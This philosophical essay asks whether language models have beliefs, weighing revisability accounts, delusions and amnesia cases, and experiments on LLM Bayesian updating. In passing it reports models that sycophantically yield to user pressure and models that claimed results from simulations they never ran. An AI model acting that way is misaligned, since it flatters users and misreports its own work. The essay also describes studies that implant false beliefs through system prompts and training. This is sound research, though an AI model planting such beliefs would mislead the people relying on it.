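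This is a large concession, because people usually ascribe beliefs to explain actions. They say, for example, that Ines takes a mug to the kitchen because she believes the pot is full. If Helton is right, a state that Ines couldn't revise might send her there just as well. So a state that couldn't be revised, in a person or a machine, might still do most of what people expect beliefs to do.

Bishop also asks how much effort revision may take. In one example, a sportswriter holds a mistaken mathematical view that she could correct only by working on it for nearly all her remaining years. A year later she no longer has enough time, so she seems to have lost the belief just by getting older. Helton replies that there may be no sharp line between what someone can and can't revise, and so none between what is and isn't a belief.

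### Arguing from what ought to be

Van Leeuwen largely agrees with Helton's conclusion but thinks she argues for it backwards. In his example, Pam and Fritz say that their dog, Ireland, ought to come when they call her. If she ought to come, then she can, but it would be silly to conclude from what they say that Ireland can hear. Pam and Fritz should test her hearing and then decide whether they were expecting too much.

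Helton replied that she doesn't rely on the norm alone. If it turned out that people could revise few or none of their mental states, she would give up the revisability view, because she is more certain that people have beliefs than of any theory of what beliefs are.

In her 2020 paper, Helton for this reason gives up a similar norm that seems right, that people ought to form their beliefs on good evidence. Mandelbaum has argued from psychological experiments that people automatically believe whatever they entertain, however poor the support for it. If he is right, and people can't do otherwise, a parallel argument about forming beliefs would show that people have no beliefs. Helton isn't certain that he is right, but she says that a norm with that consequence isn't a real norm.

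Mandelbaum's evidence is compatible with the view that beliefs must be open to revision, because a person can accept a claim without evidence and still give it up when evidence arrives. Helton's draft describes an experiment by Schwind and colleagues on neuro-enhancement, the use of medicine to make people cleverer, more artistic or more athletic. The researchers asked participants for their opinions and offered them eight arguments, four on each side. Participants tended to pick an argument they already agreed with, and their views hardly changed. When the researchers encouraged people to read an argument from the other side, they moderated their views. This shows that people were able to revise their views even when they weren't doing so, at least on a topic where few of them had much to lose.

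Helton starts out nearly certain that humans have many beliefs, and she will adjust her theory rather than give that up. Nobody can start out similarly certain that language models have beliefs, so if a model turned out to be unable to revise any of its states, Helton would have no reason to change the theory.

### A reason that doesn't depend on obligations

Flores defends the ability requirement by asking what people use the concept of belief for. She thinks one important use is to identify when it's worth trying to reason with someone. If a colleague says that Ines believes the pot is full, the listener learns that he could change her mind by showing her that it's empty. He wouldn't learn this if the colleague said that Ines was only imagining a full pot.

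Flores argues that being open to revision means having a capacity to respond rationally to evidence. Tiredness, pride or social pressure may mask this capacity, meaning that they stop it from working without removing it. She thinks it would be too weak to require only that a belief could possibly change, since a freak accident could alter almost any state, and too strong to require that it be easy to change, since many beliefs are hard to shift.

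The capacity doesn't require language or reflection. Flores thinks honeybees probably have it, because they seem to update a mental map when another bee dances to show them where pollen is. She contrasts them with caterpillars that climb trees by moving towards the light. When experimenters put a light at the bottom of the tree, the caterpillars climb down and starve. A simple mechanism slows the legs on the brighter side, and new information doesn't change what it does.

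The argument's weak point is that people also use the concept of belief to predict and explain what others do. Flores replies that desires help with that too, so this use doesn't single out belief. But a theory can be more specific about what beliefs contribute to explanation. Ines's desire for coffee and her representation of the pot as full contribute differently to explaining why she goes to the kitchen, and representationalists can distinguish the two without mentioning revision. Flores gives a good reason to care whether a state responds to evidence, but she doesn't show that an unresponsive state can't be a belief. In a note, she says she is open to treating the capacity to respond to evidence as typical of belief rather than strictly necessary.

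### Delusions

Clinical delusions are the best-known human test case for these requirements. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Delusion* (2009) describes them as symptoms of disorders such as schizophrenia and dementia. Examples of delusions include the Cotard delusion, in which patients say they are dead or disembodied, and erotomania, in which they say a person of higher status loves them. The standard psychiatric manual defines delusions partly by their failure to change when evidence conflicts with them.

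Philosophers disagree about whether delusions, which resist evidence, are beliefs. Currie and Ravenscroft hold that beliefs respond to evidence, and class delusions as imaginings. Bayne and Pacherie, and Bortolotti, hold that delusions are beliefs, and conclude that beliefs needn't respond to evidence. Patients' behavior gives some support to this second view. In one review of 260 patients with the Capgras delusion, who say that an impostor has replaced someone close to them, 18% had attacked the supposed impostor. Such attacks are hard to explain unless the patients believed what they said.

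Flores (2021), in *Delusional Evidence-Responsiveness*, rejects the assumption shared by both sides and argues that patients with delusions can be capable of responding to evidence even if they rarely do. Strange perceptual experiences, cognitive biases and the wish to keep the delusion all make it harder for them to respond. Similarly, a runner may be capable of finishing ten kilometres in under forty minutes but do it only when she is rested, uninjured and trying hard.

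A patient called J.K., who said that she was dead, could feel her heart beating. She reasoned that since she could feel it while dead, the feeling couldn't be evidence that she was alive. She agreed that other people wouldn't feel their hearts beat if they were dead, but said that her experience was unique. Flores points out that J.K. tried to reconcile the evidence with her belief rather than ignoring it. As Flores recognises, this doesn't strongly support the view that J.K. could respond to evidence rationally, because people who can't do that can still explain evidence away.

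The case of LU, a patient who also said that she was dead, gives better support. When her examiners asked how she had known that her grandmother was dead, she said that her grandmother had been still, with her eyes closed. LU admitted that she herself was moving and talking, and became less sure that she was dead. Within a week the delusion seemed to have gone. It could have lifted for some other reason, but patients also describe using evidence to argue themselves out of delusions, and Flores notes that talking therapies built around counter-evidence succeed fairly often.

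Some patients avoid evidence altogether. Robert Chapman, who recovered from grandiose and paranoid delusions, wrote that he had been afraid to check his ideas against reality in case doing so deflated them. Flores argues that such fear would make little sense if the evidence couldn't have changed his mind.

This makes a good case for many patients. Flores extends it to all delusions, or nearly all, using examples from different diagnoses, which is reasonable but leaves room for exceptions. She says that delusions usually pass with time, at least outside degenerative brain disease. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science adds the difficulty that some delusions are unfalsifiable in practice, so it's unclear what evidence the patient is failing to respond to. If no evidence at all could change a delusion, Flores and Helton would say that the patient doesn't believe it, Bortolotti could still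 say that he does, and more facts about the patient wouldn't settle the disagreement.

### Faith, and Elvis

Van Leeuwen thinks that many religious convictions differ in kind from ordinary beliefs. In his commentary on Helton's draft, he imagines two people in September 1977, a month after Elvis Presley's death. Sam missed the news, assumes Elvis is alive and plans to look up his concert dates. Terry heard the news, rejected it and set up a shrine. A newspaper would change Sam's mind at once, but more evidence might only make Terry more devoted. Van Leeuwen says that Sam has a factual belief and Terry has a "religious credence", by which he doesn't mean a degree of belief. Neil Levy disagrees and argues that religious beliefs are factual beliefs.

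In the draft, Helton said that a conviction someone reached by a leap of faith and could never revise wouldn't be a belief, even if it led the person to pray and go to services. In the published paper, she doesn't take a side on religion and says only that we should ask whether people are able to revise their convictions, rather than whether they tend to. Some people do leave their religion because they can't reconcile it with the suffering they see, while others never would. So the ability requirement doesn't separate religious convictions as a group from convictions about, say, concert dates. Two people with the same religion could differ in whether their convictions meet it.

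### Four cases compared

The table applies each requirement to a partisan who still believes his party's claims after reading strong evidence against them, a patient whose delusion has persisted despite every attempt to change it, a person who believes that nothing is both round and square, and a printed encyclopedia.

| | Ought to revise | Able to revise | Strongly inclined to revise | Always revises |
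|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stubborn partisan | Yes | Probably, if pride or loyalty is what stops him | No | No |
| Patient with a fixed delusion | Yes, unless inability cancels the obligation | Disputed: yes if something masks the ability, no if he lacks it | No | No |
| Belief that nothing is both round and square | Passes trivially | Passes trivially | Passes trivially | Passes trivially |
| Printed encyclopedia | No, though its editors ought to correct it | No, though its editors can print a new edition | No | No |

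If believers had to be strongly inclined to revise their beliefs, or always had to do so, neither the partisan nor the encyclopedia would count as a believer. Both the "ought" requirement and the ability requirement distinguish him from the book without demanding that he be reasonable. But the "ought" requirement only states a rule that applies to him, whereas the ability requirement is based on something he can probably do and a book can't. This is an attraction of Helton's view, and of Flores's.

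Beliefs that pass trivially, because no evidence could count against them, are more troublesome. An encyclopedia may contain the sentence "Nothing is both round and square", and no evidence could count against that sentence either, so it passes too. Helton can reply that a printed sentence isn't a mental state, so the question of revising it doesn't arise. But whether a language model's internal states are mental is part of the dispute. The most obvious difference between the person and the book is that she can revise other beliefs. That ability belongs to the whole system, and Shanahan's condition also applies to the whole system.

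### When only some states can change

Suppose a language model reads a reliable report that Burundi has changed its name, and always uses the new name afterwards. But it keeps giving Bujumbura as the capital, whatever anyone shows it, although the government moved the capital to Gitega years ago.

Under Shanahan's condition, one answer the model can't revise does little to undermine the claim that it has beliefs. Under Helton's, the state behind the name could be a belief while the state behind the capital could not, even if both guide the model's answers equally well. There would then be no single answer to whether the model believes what it says, and neither example would settle whether its other answers express beliefs.

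Helton's qualifications affect when a model counts as unable to revise its answer. Developers could retrain the model until it gave the right capital, but that is more like repairing Sheryl's lesion than showing her a flyer, so it doesn't count as an ability the model already has. Failing to respond to one correction doesn't prove that the model is unable to revise, as the delusional patients show, because it may respond to stronger evidence or to the same evidence in a different context.

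It is less clear how to apply her distinction between mechanisms and mental states to a language model. To judge the father, she keeps his mechanisms fixed and imagines him without his love. In a language model, the same weights store what it has learned about Burundi and whatever skill it has in handling evidence, so we can't simply keep one and vary the other. The context is easier to vary. If the model keeps saying "Bujumbura" because of an instruction to stand by its earlier answers, someone can delete the instruction and try again.

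If nothing changes the model's state, the model is in Sheryl's position, and the case for denying that Sheryl has a belief is weak. She looks like a believer partly because the rest of her mind responds to evidence. For example, she would notice if it wasn't Friday or if her shopping list was out of date. A model's stuck state could be a belief for the same reason, provided the states around it respond to evidence as well as hers do.

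## Whether models change their answers in response to evidence

Stoljar and Zhang (2024), in *Why ChatGPT doesn't think*, argue that thinkers are by nature rational, that ChatGPT doesn't respond correctly to its evidence, and that it therefore doesn't think. If they are right, ChatGPT also has no beliefs to reason from. Unlike Helton, who asks whether a believer is able to revise each of her beliefs, they ask how well a system handles its evidence overall, which researchers can measure.

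Gottlieb, Kemp and Trager (2026), in *How LLMs Might Think*, set out the argument like this:

1. If language models think, they are rational.
2. If language models think, they are not rational.
3. So language models do not think.

The premises seem to contradict each other, but both can be true if language models don't think.

"Rational" here means that most of a thinker's inferences are correct, and an inference is correct if the beliefs it starts from entail or support the belief it ends with. People who misjudge odds in psychology experiments can still be rational in this sense. To defend the claim that thinkers are rational, Stoljar and Zhang imagine an individual who never responds correctly to its evidence. They think it would be better to conclude that this individual isn't a thinker than that it is an extremely bad thinker.

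Stoljar and Zhang's case against models, as Gottlieb and colleagues report it, depends on what a model's beliefs would be about. They think a model would always start from beliefs about statistical patterns among words. If it inferred "Burundi is south of Rwanda" from "The word 'Burundi' usually comes after 'The country to the south of Rwanda is'", it would be confusing words with the things they stand for. If its conclusions were also about words, its inferences might be correct, but none would be about Burundi.

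### What a model's evidence is

If the evidence is the training text, Stoljar and Zhang's argument is reasonable but not conclusive. Facts about what people write can support conclusions about the world. If a hundred publishers check the map and then print that Burundi is south of Rwanda, it very probably is. This reasoning requires grounds for trusting publishers, and it's fair to ask where a model would get them. But training on text needn't limit a model to beliefs about words in the first place.

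The argument looks much weaker if the evidence is the text in the prompt. Suppose a model gives Bujumbura as the capital of Burundi. A user pastes in a news report that the government has moved to Gitega and asks again. The report supports "Gitega", so a model that switches its answer has responded correctly to the evidence. We would then need experiments to find out whether models are rational, and the answer could differ from one model to the next.

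Finally, the evidence might have to come from the world itself, which is roughly the view of Hofweber and colleagues. They say that people get evidence by perceiving things and by learning from one another, and that it's unclear what would count as evidence for a language model. They conclude that rules about changing one's beliefs over time do not yet apply to models. On this view, a model that ignored the news report would be arational rather than irrational, because those rules don't apply to it.

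But Hofweber and colleagues count learning from others as a source of evidence for people, and a user who types that the coffee pot is empty seems to be telling the model something. They also say a camera could in principle give a model something like perception. Some systems already answer questions about live camera images, so the "not yet" may be out of date for those systems.

### Thinking only by association

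Gottlieb and colleagues reject the premise that thinkers must be rational. A maths teacher who finds a bad step in a student's proof concludes that the student reasoned badly, not that the student didn't reason. They also describe lions that have learned to attack giraffes stuck in a sandy riverbed. A lioness who misjudges sand that is slightly too shallow may get kicked in the head, but she has still made an inference on at least one theory of inference. Since bad reasoning is a kind of thinking, an irrational model would have to be a thinker.

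This is right about individual mistakes, but it is less convincing against Stoljar and Zhang's imagined case. The student and the lioness get plenty of other things right, which is partly why we call their mistakes reasoning.

Gottlieb and colleagues suggest that if models think, they probably think only by association, which means that one thought brings up another without being a reason for it. Suppose someone eats lutefisk, a Nordic fish dish, and vomits. Learning that someone had poisoned that plate won't break the association, so the smell may still make him feel sick. The association may fade if he meets the smell many times without getting sick (extinction), or change if he learns to connect the smell with something pleasant (counterconditioning). They propose that a transition between thoughts is probably associative if it responds directly only to these methods, and not to reasons.

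They think training fits this description. A toy model that has seen only the sentence "colorless green ideas sleep furiously" will predict "furiously" after "sleep". If developers then train it on Wikipedia, where the two words rarely occur together, the link weakens, as in extinction. When human raters give low scores to replies such as "that's a stupid question", the effect resembles counterconditioning.

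Conversation is harder to classify. Given the pairs 1 and 3, 2 and 5, and 3 and 7, a model can work out that 4 goes with 9. Gottlieb and colleagues grant that this doesn't look much like association, but they deny that a model in a conversation is responding to reasons. They argue that acting on a reason requires believing it, and that a model's beliefs, if it has any, are in its weights. Since the weights don't change during a conversation, they conclude that the model can't come to believe anything a user types.

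That argument leaves out short-lived beliefs. Gottlieb and colleagues themselves count momentary judgements as thoughts, and a network's internal states change as it processes a message. A driver who brakes because a ball has rolled into the road acts on a reason, even if she forgets the ball a minute later. Gottlieb and colleagues' test also supports the opposite conclusion. One sentence can change a model's answer about a capital city without repetition or reward, but it couldn't change the man's dislike of lutefisk.

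A model can change its answer without responding to reasons. It would help to know whether the size of the change matches the strength of the evidence, and for that we need to measure the model's confidence before and after it sees the evidence.

### Reading a credence from next-token probabilities

Hofweber and colleagues propose to get this measure by asking the model a question. To find its credence in a claim *p*, they give it the text "Is it the case that *p*?" and look at the probabilities of what comes next. They add up the probabilities of all the ways of agreeing, such as "yes" and "yeah", and call the total *as(p)*. They do the same for the ways of disagreeing and call that total *ds(p)*. The credence is then

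$$cr(p) = \frac{as(p)}{as(p) + ds(p)}$$

Suppose a model gives a total probability of 0.60 to agreeing, 0.15 to disagreeing, and 0.25 to evasions such as "As an AI language model, I cannot address this". Its credence is 0.60 / (0.60 + 0.15), or 0.80. Excluding the evasions keeps them from making the model look less confident than it is. Hofweber and colleagues also exclude phrases such as "I am quite sure", so that they can check whether a model sounds as confident as it is.

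They say that the probability a model gives to "yes" measures only the belief it reveals, and that this measure would fail for a model able to lie. It could also fail for a model that tends to agree with people, because the probability would rise when the user seemed to want a "yes".

Credences should fit together, so a model whose credence that the coffee machine is broken is 0.6 should have a credence of 0.4 that it isn't. Hofweber and colleagues think that this rule doesn't apply to a network trained only to continue text, because people contradict one another in writing and a good copy of their writing will contain contradictions. But they think it does apply to a model that developers have trained further to be truthful.

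Their reason comes from a proof by the philosopher James Joyce. Suppose the model has a credence of 0.6 that the machine is broken and also 0.6 that it isn't. We can score its inaccuracy by squaring each credence's distance from the truth (1 for a true claim, 0 for a false one) and adding the squares. Whether or not the machine is broken, the score is 0.16 + 0.36 = 0.52. Credences of 0.5 and 0.5, which add up to 1, would be more accurate either way, with a score of 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.50. Joyce showed that for any incoherent set of credences, some coherent set is more accurate whatever the facts are.

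Whether models obey the rule depends partly on how researchers ask. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, tested three models on questions about future events, such as whether a film would score 95% or higher on a review site. They looked for sets of probabilities that would guarantee a loss for anyone who bet on them. For example, someone who gives 0.6 to one outcome and 0.5 to the only alternative would pay $1.10 for two tickets that together return exactly $1.

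When the researchers asked related questions in separate conversations, they found such inconsistencies in more than half of the 30 scenarios for almost every model and rule they tested. Asking the same questions in one conversation reduced the rate to 10% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and to a single scenario for Gemma-4-31B, a smaller Google model. So coherent credences, where they exist, seem to belong to an instance of a model rather than to its weights.

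*Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) likewise finds little exact coherence, but reports that modest adjustments were generally enough to make a model's probabilities coherent. It also distinguishes how strong a belief is from how stable it is. A model might have a credence of 0.8 in each of two claims but give up one much more easily than the other.

### Bayes' rule

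Bayes' rule says how far a piece of evidence should move a credence. If *H* is a claim and *E* is the evidence, then

$$P(H \mid E) = \frac{P(E \mid H)\,P(H)}{P(E \mid H)\,P(H) + P(E \mid \text{not } H)\,P(\text{not } H)}$$

*P(H)* is the credence before the evidence arrives, which statisticians call the prior. *P(H | E)* is the credence afterwards, called the posterior.

Suppose Ines's credence that the office coffee machine is broken is 0.30. A colleague tells her that it is. He would say this with probability 0.8 if it were broken, and with probability 0.2 if it weren't, perhaps because he had confused it with the machine upstairs. Her new credence should be

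$$\frac{0.8 \times 0.30}{0.8 \times 0.30 + 0.2 \times 0.70} = \frac{0.24}{0.38} \approx 0.63$$

A second colleague, who is equally reliable and has checked for himself, now says the same thing. Ines starts from 0.63, and the same calculation takes her to about 0.87.

The second report counts in full only because it is independent of the first. If the second colleague was repeating what the first had told him, Ines should stay at 0.63. The size of her update also depends on the ratio between the two probabilities. If the first colleague was equally likely to say "It's broken" whether or not it was, his saying so should leave her at 0.30.

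### How closely models follow the rule

Filbry and colleagues also tested whether models update as Bayes' rule requires, using two tasks. In one, a version of Twenty Questions with 40 possible animals, they asked the model how probable each answer was for each animal, then used those estimates to calculate what its credences should be. In the other, ProteinWorld, the model had to classify a protein by choosing among six experiments and reading the results. The researchers invented the eight protein classes in each of five worlds and put the priors and all the relevant probabilities in the prompt, so there was one correct answer that the model couldn't have memorised.

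Five open models, including Phi-4 and Qwen-2.5-32B, did badly when they had to answer immediately. Their credences were far from the correct ones after only a few pieces of evidence. An ideal Bayesian player, which chose its own questions and experiments, ended up giving the right answer a probability at least 30 percentage points higher than the models did. In ProteinWorld, the newer models often picked the most likely protein but gave it too high or too low a probability.

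Three of the five models could generate reasoning before answering, and the results were very different when they did. In ProteinWorld, their credences came close to the correct ones, and Gemma-4-31B did as well as the ideal player throughout. The remaining mistakes were slips in arithmetic, not misunderstandings of the rule. In Twenty Questions, Gemma-4-31B stayed mostly consistent with its own estimates for up to ten questions.

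The researchers then made ProteinWorld harder, so that no simple formula gave the answer and the model had to run a simulation. Gemini 2.5 Pro set up the problem correctly and identified the need for a simulation. Models that could not run code tended to report results from simulations they had not run. Once Gemini could run Python, it wrote a working simulation and matched the ideal player.

If a model's evidence is what its prompt contains, these results count strongly against Stoljar and Zhang. The better systems get most cases right on these tasks, which is all that Stoljar and Zhang's definition of rationality requires. Stoljar and Zhang could answer that ProteinWorld tests calculation rather than belief. A statistics student can solve an exam question about imaginary proteins without believing that they exist, and a model might likewise work out what follows from a prompt without believing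 any of it. This objection applies less to Twenty Questions, because the estimates about real animals come from the model.

Chen, Jörke and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs are not (consistently) Bayesian*, also compared models with their own estimates. They measured the information processing gap, which is how far a model's update deviates from the one Bayes' rule requires. They tried several ways of having a model take in evidence. Some produced nearly Bayesian updates, while with others the model seemed to follow a rule of thumb it had learned, which often led to better performance on the task.

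They take this as a sign that the models' estimates were wrong. Suppose a model's estimates make a colleague's reports as reliable as in Ines's case, so it raises its probability from 0.30 to 0.63. If the colleague would actually say "It's broken" with probability 0.6 when it is and 0.4 when it isn't, the right answer is 0.39, and a rule of thumb that moves to 0.45 comes closer. A model can therefore revise sensibly and still fail a test of consistency with its own estimates.

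Larger models seem to follow Bayes' rule more closely. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) tested models trained only to continue text, and measured how closely each one's changes in credence correlated with the changes Bayes' rule required. This measure was strongly correlated (0.906) with the logarithm of the model's number of weights. The amount of training made no statistically significant difference.

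The figure of 0.906 describes the trend across models and doesn't mean that large models are right nine times out of ten. A model could also score perfectly while always updating half as much as it should, because a correlation ignores scale. Still, models trained only on text come closer to the rule as they grow, even though Hofweber and colleagues exempt these models from such rules.

Other experiments find errors in both directions. A rational agent can't predict which way the next piece of evidence will change her belief, because if she could, she would have changed it already. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) uses this principle to test models that reason before answering. The models overreacted to new data, and the first result seemed to erase most of their earlier beliefs.

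In poker, on the other hand, Ilanyan and Jain's *Miscalibrated Belief Updates in LLM Agents under Strategic Uncertainty* found that Meta's Llama-3.1-70B changed its answers too little. Across 1,084 judgements about what an opponent was holding, its answers were slightly closer to what the visible cards alone implied than to what the cards and the opponent's actions implied together. In Google Research's *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians*, models recommended options to a user and then saw what the user chose. Their recommendations often stopped improving after a single round. Human participants improved more than most of the models but also fell short of the ideal.

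So no single fault explains all the models' errors. *From Evidence to Belief* (2025) speculates that training text is partly responsible, because it consists mostly of well-supported claims and gives models little practice with conflicting or coincidental evidence. This explanation would fit the poker result better than the biochemical one, where the models accepted new data too readily.

*Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) compares the credences that models state with those the researchers read from the models' internal states. In early rounds, the internal credences followed Bayes' rule much more closely than the stated ones, but the models' updating got worse as the interaction went on. A model may therefore state a poor credence when its internal one is better, at least in early rounds. Filbry and colleagues also cite earlier findings that models weigh evidence differently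 depending on where it appears in the context. The order of two independent reports shouldn't matter, so Ines should end up at 0.87 whichever arrives first.

### Yielding to evidence and yielding to pressure

A model that changes its answer whenever a user objects may be going along with the user rather than responding to evidence. Researchers call this tendency sycophancy, and *BASIL* (2025) proposes to assess it by Bayesian standards.

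Bayes' rule shows how much a user's objection should change a model's credence in its answer. If a user replies "I think you're wrong" to every answer, his objection is no evidence, and the model's credence should stay the same. But some users object more often to wrong answers than to right ones. Suppose a model has a credence of 0.90 in its answer, and a user objects to 80% of wrong answers and 20% of right ones. After an objection, its credence should fall to about 0.69, but the model should keep its answer. If the user then repeats the objection three times without adding anything, the credence should hardly change again.

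An experimenter can test whether a model is responding to evidence or to pressure by keeping a claim the same and changing who makes it. *Information Discernment in Large Language Models* (2026) uses prompts of this kind, which follow the model's answer to a numerical question with the answer a certain source gave, then ask for the model's view again. A model that is weighing evidence should move further towards a reliable source's answer than towards an unreliable one's, while the source should make little difference to a model that is only giving in.

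One version of the prompt tells the model to change its answer more for reliable sources than for unreliable ones. A model that does so may just be following instructions, so the version that only asks what it thinks now is a better test of whether it weighs sources without being told to.

In *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, Gupta, Corona and colleagues gave models sequences of tosses from biased coins. When explicit instructions about a coin's bias conflicted with the tosses, the tosses had more influence on the models' answers. The models broadly followed Bayes' rule, and their errors came mainly from poor starting credences. This is encouraging, but it doesn't show that the same models would keep their answers in an argument, because a user who keeps insisting puts more pressure on a model than an instruction about a coin does.

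It also helps to compare what a model recommends with what it says it believes. *Do LLMs Act Like Rational Agents?* (2026) studies medical diagnosis and works out conditions under which the probabilities a model reports can't be the true beliefs of any rational agent. Suppose a user insists that a patient has flu, and the model agrees that flu is 90% likely but keeps recommending the treatment for pneumonia. Unless the model has some other reason for recommending that treatment, the 90% probably reflects politeness rather than belief.

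A model's own output can change its answers without giving it any evidence. If it guesses that the next coin toss will be heads and that guess becomes part of its context, the guess adds no information about the coin. *From Drift to Coherence* (2026) tracks how a model's probabilities change as it conditions on its own output. Those probabilities shouldn't drift in any direction on average, but the paper cites a 2024 analysis by Falck and colleagues in which modern models failed this requirement. Some cases where a model seems to be settling on an answer could therefore be effects of its earlier guesses.

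### Revising and imitating someone who revises

People often concede points in writing, so a network trained on their text will learn to produce concessions. A reply such as "You're right, I was mistaken" is therefore weak evidence that a model has revised anything. Suppose a user says that the office coffee machine is broken, and the model thanks her for the correction. If it then tells her to offer her visitors coffee from the machine, it has imitated someone changing their mind without taking the correction into account.

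The evidence would be much better if the model also changed its other answers to fit. For example, it might suggest a café for the visitors or leave the coffee machine off a list of working equipment. It should also change its answers back if the user explains that she meant the machine upstairs. The change should appear outside conversation too. If the same information is in the context, the model should give a lower probability to "The coffee machine is working" in a draft email. Imitating one polite exchange wouldn't produce all these effects.

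Matching people's average answers is a weaker sign that a model is updating on evidence. *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026) compares GPT-4o and Claude with data from a 2019 study of people, including a scenario about whether a man or a woman is a doctor or a nurse. Both models came close to the Bayesian answer, as people had. But their answers depended heavily on the order of the questions, which shouldn't matter to someone weighing the evidence, and their estimates seemed to come from fixed rules rather than graded probabilities.

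*Reasoning aligns language models to human cognition* (2026) finds that models draw conclusions in a more human-like way when they reason before answering, although they still gather information differently from people. A model might make human mistakes because it revises its answers somewhat as people do, or because it has learned to reproduce those mistakes. Both explanations predict the same behavior, so the finding is hard to interpret.

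Invented problems such as ProteinWorld are more useful because no one has written down the right answer for the model to copy. The model may well have learned Bayes' rule from textbooks, as students do, but applying it correctly to a new case takes more than repetition. A system can also acquire this ability through imitation. *BASIL* describes a study that trained models on the predictions of an ideal Bayesian reasoner. The benefits appeared to carry over to tasks outside the training, which copying answers alone couldn't explain.

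Fiction could provide a direct test. An experimenter could ask a model to write a scene in which a geographer reads a forged letter and comes to believe that the capital of Burundi is Paris. If the experimenter then asks, outside the story, what the capital is, and the model still answers "Gitega", only the character has changed her mind. Next, the experimenter could show the model a real government notice that the capital has moved again. If the model now gives the new capital outside the story, but has the geographer go on believing it is Paris because she hasn't seen the notice, it is keeping its own answer separate from her beliefs, which imitating her wouldn't explain.

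## Revisions that last, and which thing does the revising

A language model that switches its answer from "Bujumbura" to "Gitega" after reading a news report may still give the next user "Bujumbura", because the report was only in the first user's context. Neither Shanahan's condition nor Helton's, as described so far, specifies how long a revision must last. If believers had to keep their revisions, a bare model and some people would fail to qualify, however well they handled the evidence at the time.

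### Two men who could not keep what they learned

In 1953, a surgeon in Hartford, Connecticut, tried to relieve Henry Molaison's severe epilepsy by removing much of the hippocampus from both sides of his brain. People need the hippocampus to store new memories of facts and events. The operation left Molaison, who was 27, with dense anterograde amnesia, so he could form almost no lasting memories of anything that happened afterwards. He could still talk, reason and remember much of his youth.

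He could hold on to something new as long as he kept attending to it. When a researcher asked him to remember the number 584, he spent about fifteen minutes working out sums that led back to it, and could then still give the number. A minute or so later, he had forgotten both the number and the sums.

Some kinds of learning survived. The psychologist Brenda Milner had him trace the outline of a star while he could see his hand only in a mirror. He got better at it over three days, although each day he had no memory of doing it before. Decades later, researchers gave him the same crosswords repeatedly, and he learned to answer "polio" to a clue about the Salk vaccine. He had known about polio before his operation, and the vaccine came into use afterward, so he seems to have attached a little new information to something he already knew.

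Clive Wearing, a British musician, lost more of his memory in 1985, when a herpes virus infected his brain and destroyed the hippocampus. Afterwards he could remember new events for less than a minute. In his diary he repeatedly wrote that he was now awake for the first time, and he crossed out the earlier entries as false. He still knew his wife and could still play the piano. Over the years he learned his way around the home where he lived, though he couldn't describe the route.

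Denying that these men had beliefs would be very odd. Wearing believed that Deborah was his wife, as he had before he fell ill. Other beliefs lasted only moments. If Molaison saw water running down the window and looked for an umbrella, he believed that it was raining, and he would have stopped believing it if someone had shown him a gardener with a hose. He would soon forget the episode, but that doesn't change what he believed at the time.

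Molaison's family once told him that a favourite uncle had died. He grieved, forgot, and later asked when his uncle was coming to visit. Each time he heard the news again, he was as upset as before. This is hard to explain unless he had gone back to believing that his uncle was alive, yet no evidence could have ended that belief for good. If Helton required revisions to last, she would have to deny that he believed it. She would also have to deny that he believed most of what he had learned before the operation, since he could permanently revise hardly any of it. That is much harder to accept than her verdict on Sheryl, who had lost the ability to revise just one view. Helton's requirement is more plausible if a revision counts even when the person later loses it.

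But both men had spent decades learning and remembering things. Perhaps we credit them with momentary beliefs only because they could draw on what they had learned. Real cases don't quite test this. The neuroscientist Faraneh Vargha-Khadem and her colleagues described three young people whose hippocampal damage dated from birth or childhood, but all three had learned to read and had picked up a fairly normal stock of facts at school. We would have to imagine a woman who has woken every morning of her life with the same knowledge and by nightfall forgets everything she learned that day. If she sees the rain at noon and takes an umbrella, it still seems natural to say she believes it is raining.

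### How far the comparison goes

Like Molaison, a language model with fixed weights can accept a correction, reason from it for an hour, and then give the outdated answer again the next day.

Molaison's hand became steadier with practice, whereas a model could repeat the same exercise a thousand times in use without any change to its weights. But a model can keep a correction far longer than either man could, because a modern context can hold the text of several novels. The correction stays there exactly as the user typed it, even if the model relies on it less than it should.

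The comparison also assumes that the same person learns something and later forgets it. Molaison was the same man on Tuesday as on Monday, so it makes sense to say that by Tuesday he had forgotten his uncle's death. Suppose a user opens two chat windows and gives the correction about Gitega in only one. Nothing in the other window has forgotten the correction, because nobody gave it there. Whether starting a new conversation is like meeting Molaison on a new day, or more like talking to his brother instead, depends on what we take the believer to be.

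### Writing it down

The simplest way to make a correction last is to store it as a note that the software adds to the context of each new conversation. The philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers argued in 1998 that a written note can be enough for a person to believe something. Their example is Otto, a man with Alzheimer's disease who has written a museum's address in a notebook. He always carries the notebook, consults it without hesitation and trusts what he finds there. They conclude that he believes the museum is on 53rd Street even before he looks it up. Many philosophers disagree, but the example suggests checking whether a model relies on a note the way Otto relies on his notebook.

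Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, found that a model's reliance on text in its context can be shallow. They tried to get Meta's Llama 3.3 70B to accept false claims, such as that people normally bake cakes at 450°F rather than 350°F. For each claim, another model wrote 20 system prompts (instructions placed before the user's first message), and the researchers used the most convincing one. Llama then applied the claim in related tasks, such as writing code for a smart oven. But it often abandoned the claim when the researchers told it to answer from common sense and first principles, or when another model argued with it.

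These notes conflicted with what the weights already stored. A note that a user is vegetarian doesn't, so the result may not apply to the notes that chatbots usually keep.

Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, tried to train a model to trust claims placed in its prompt. They trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on documents about thousands of false claims. Each claim appeared in a marked slot in the prompt, before the documents that assumed it. After training, they put new claims in the slot. They counted a reply as showing belief only if the model acted on the claim and never mentioned the prompt as its source, even in its reasoning. On simple questions, 9% of the original model's replies met this standard, compared with 65% after training on 100 claims and 86% after training on 10,000.

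Their measure is stricter than an ordinary test of belief. The original model often went along with a claim but nearly always said where it had come from, which counted as a failure. Ines might say "Tom told me the machine is broken" and believe that it is. A model that writes "the provided facts state that" may be playing along with an instruction, or it may accept the claim and be open about its source, and the measure counts both as failures. The trained models did worst on events after their training data ended because they attributed those claims to the prompt, which was in fact their only source.

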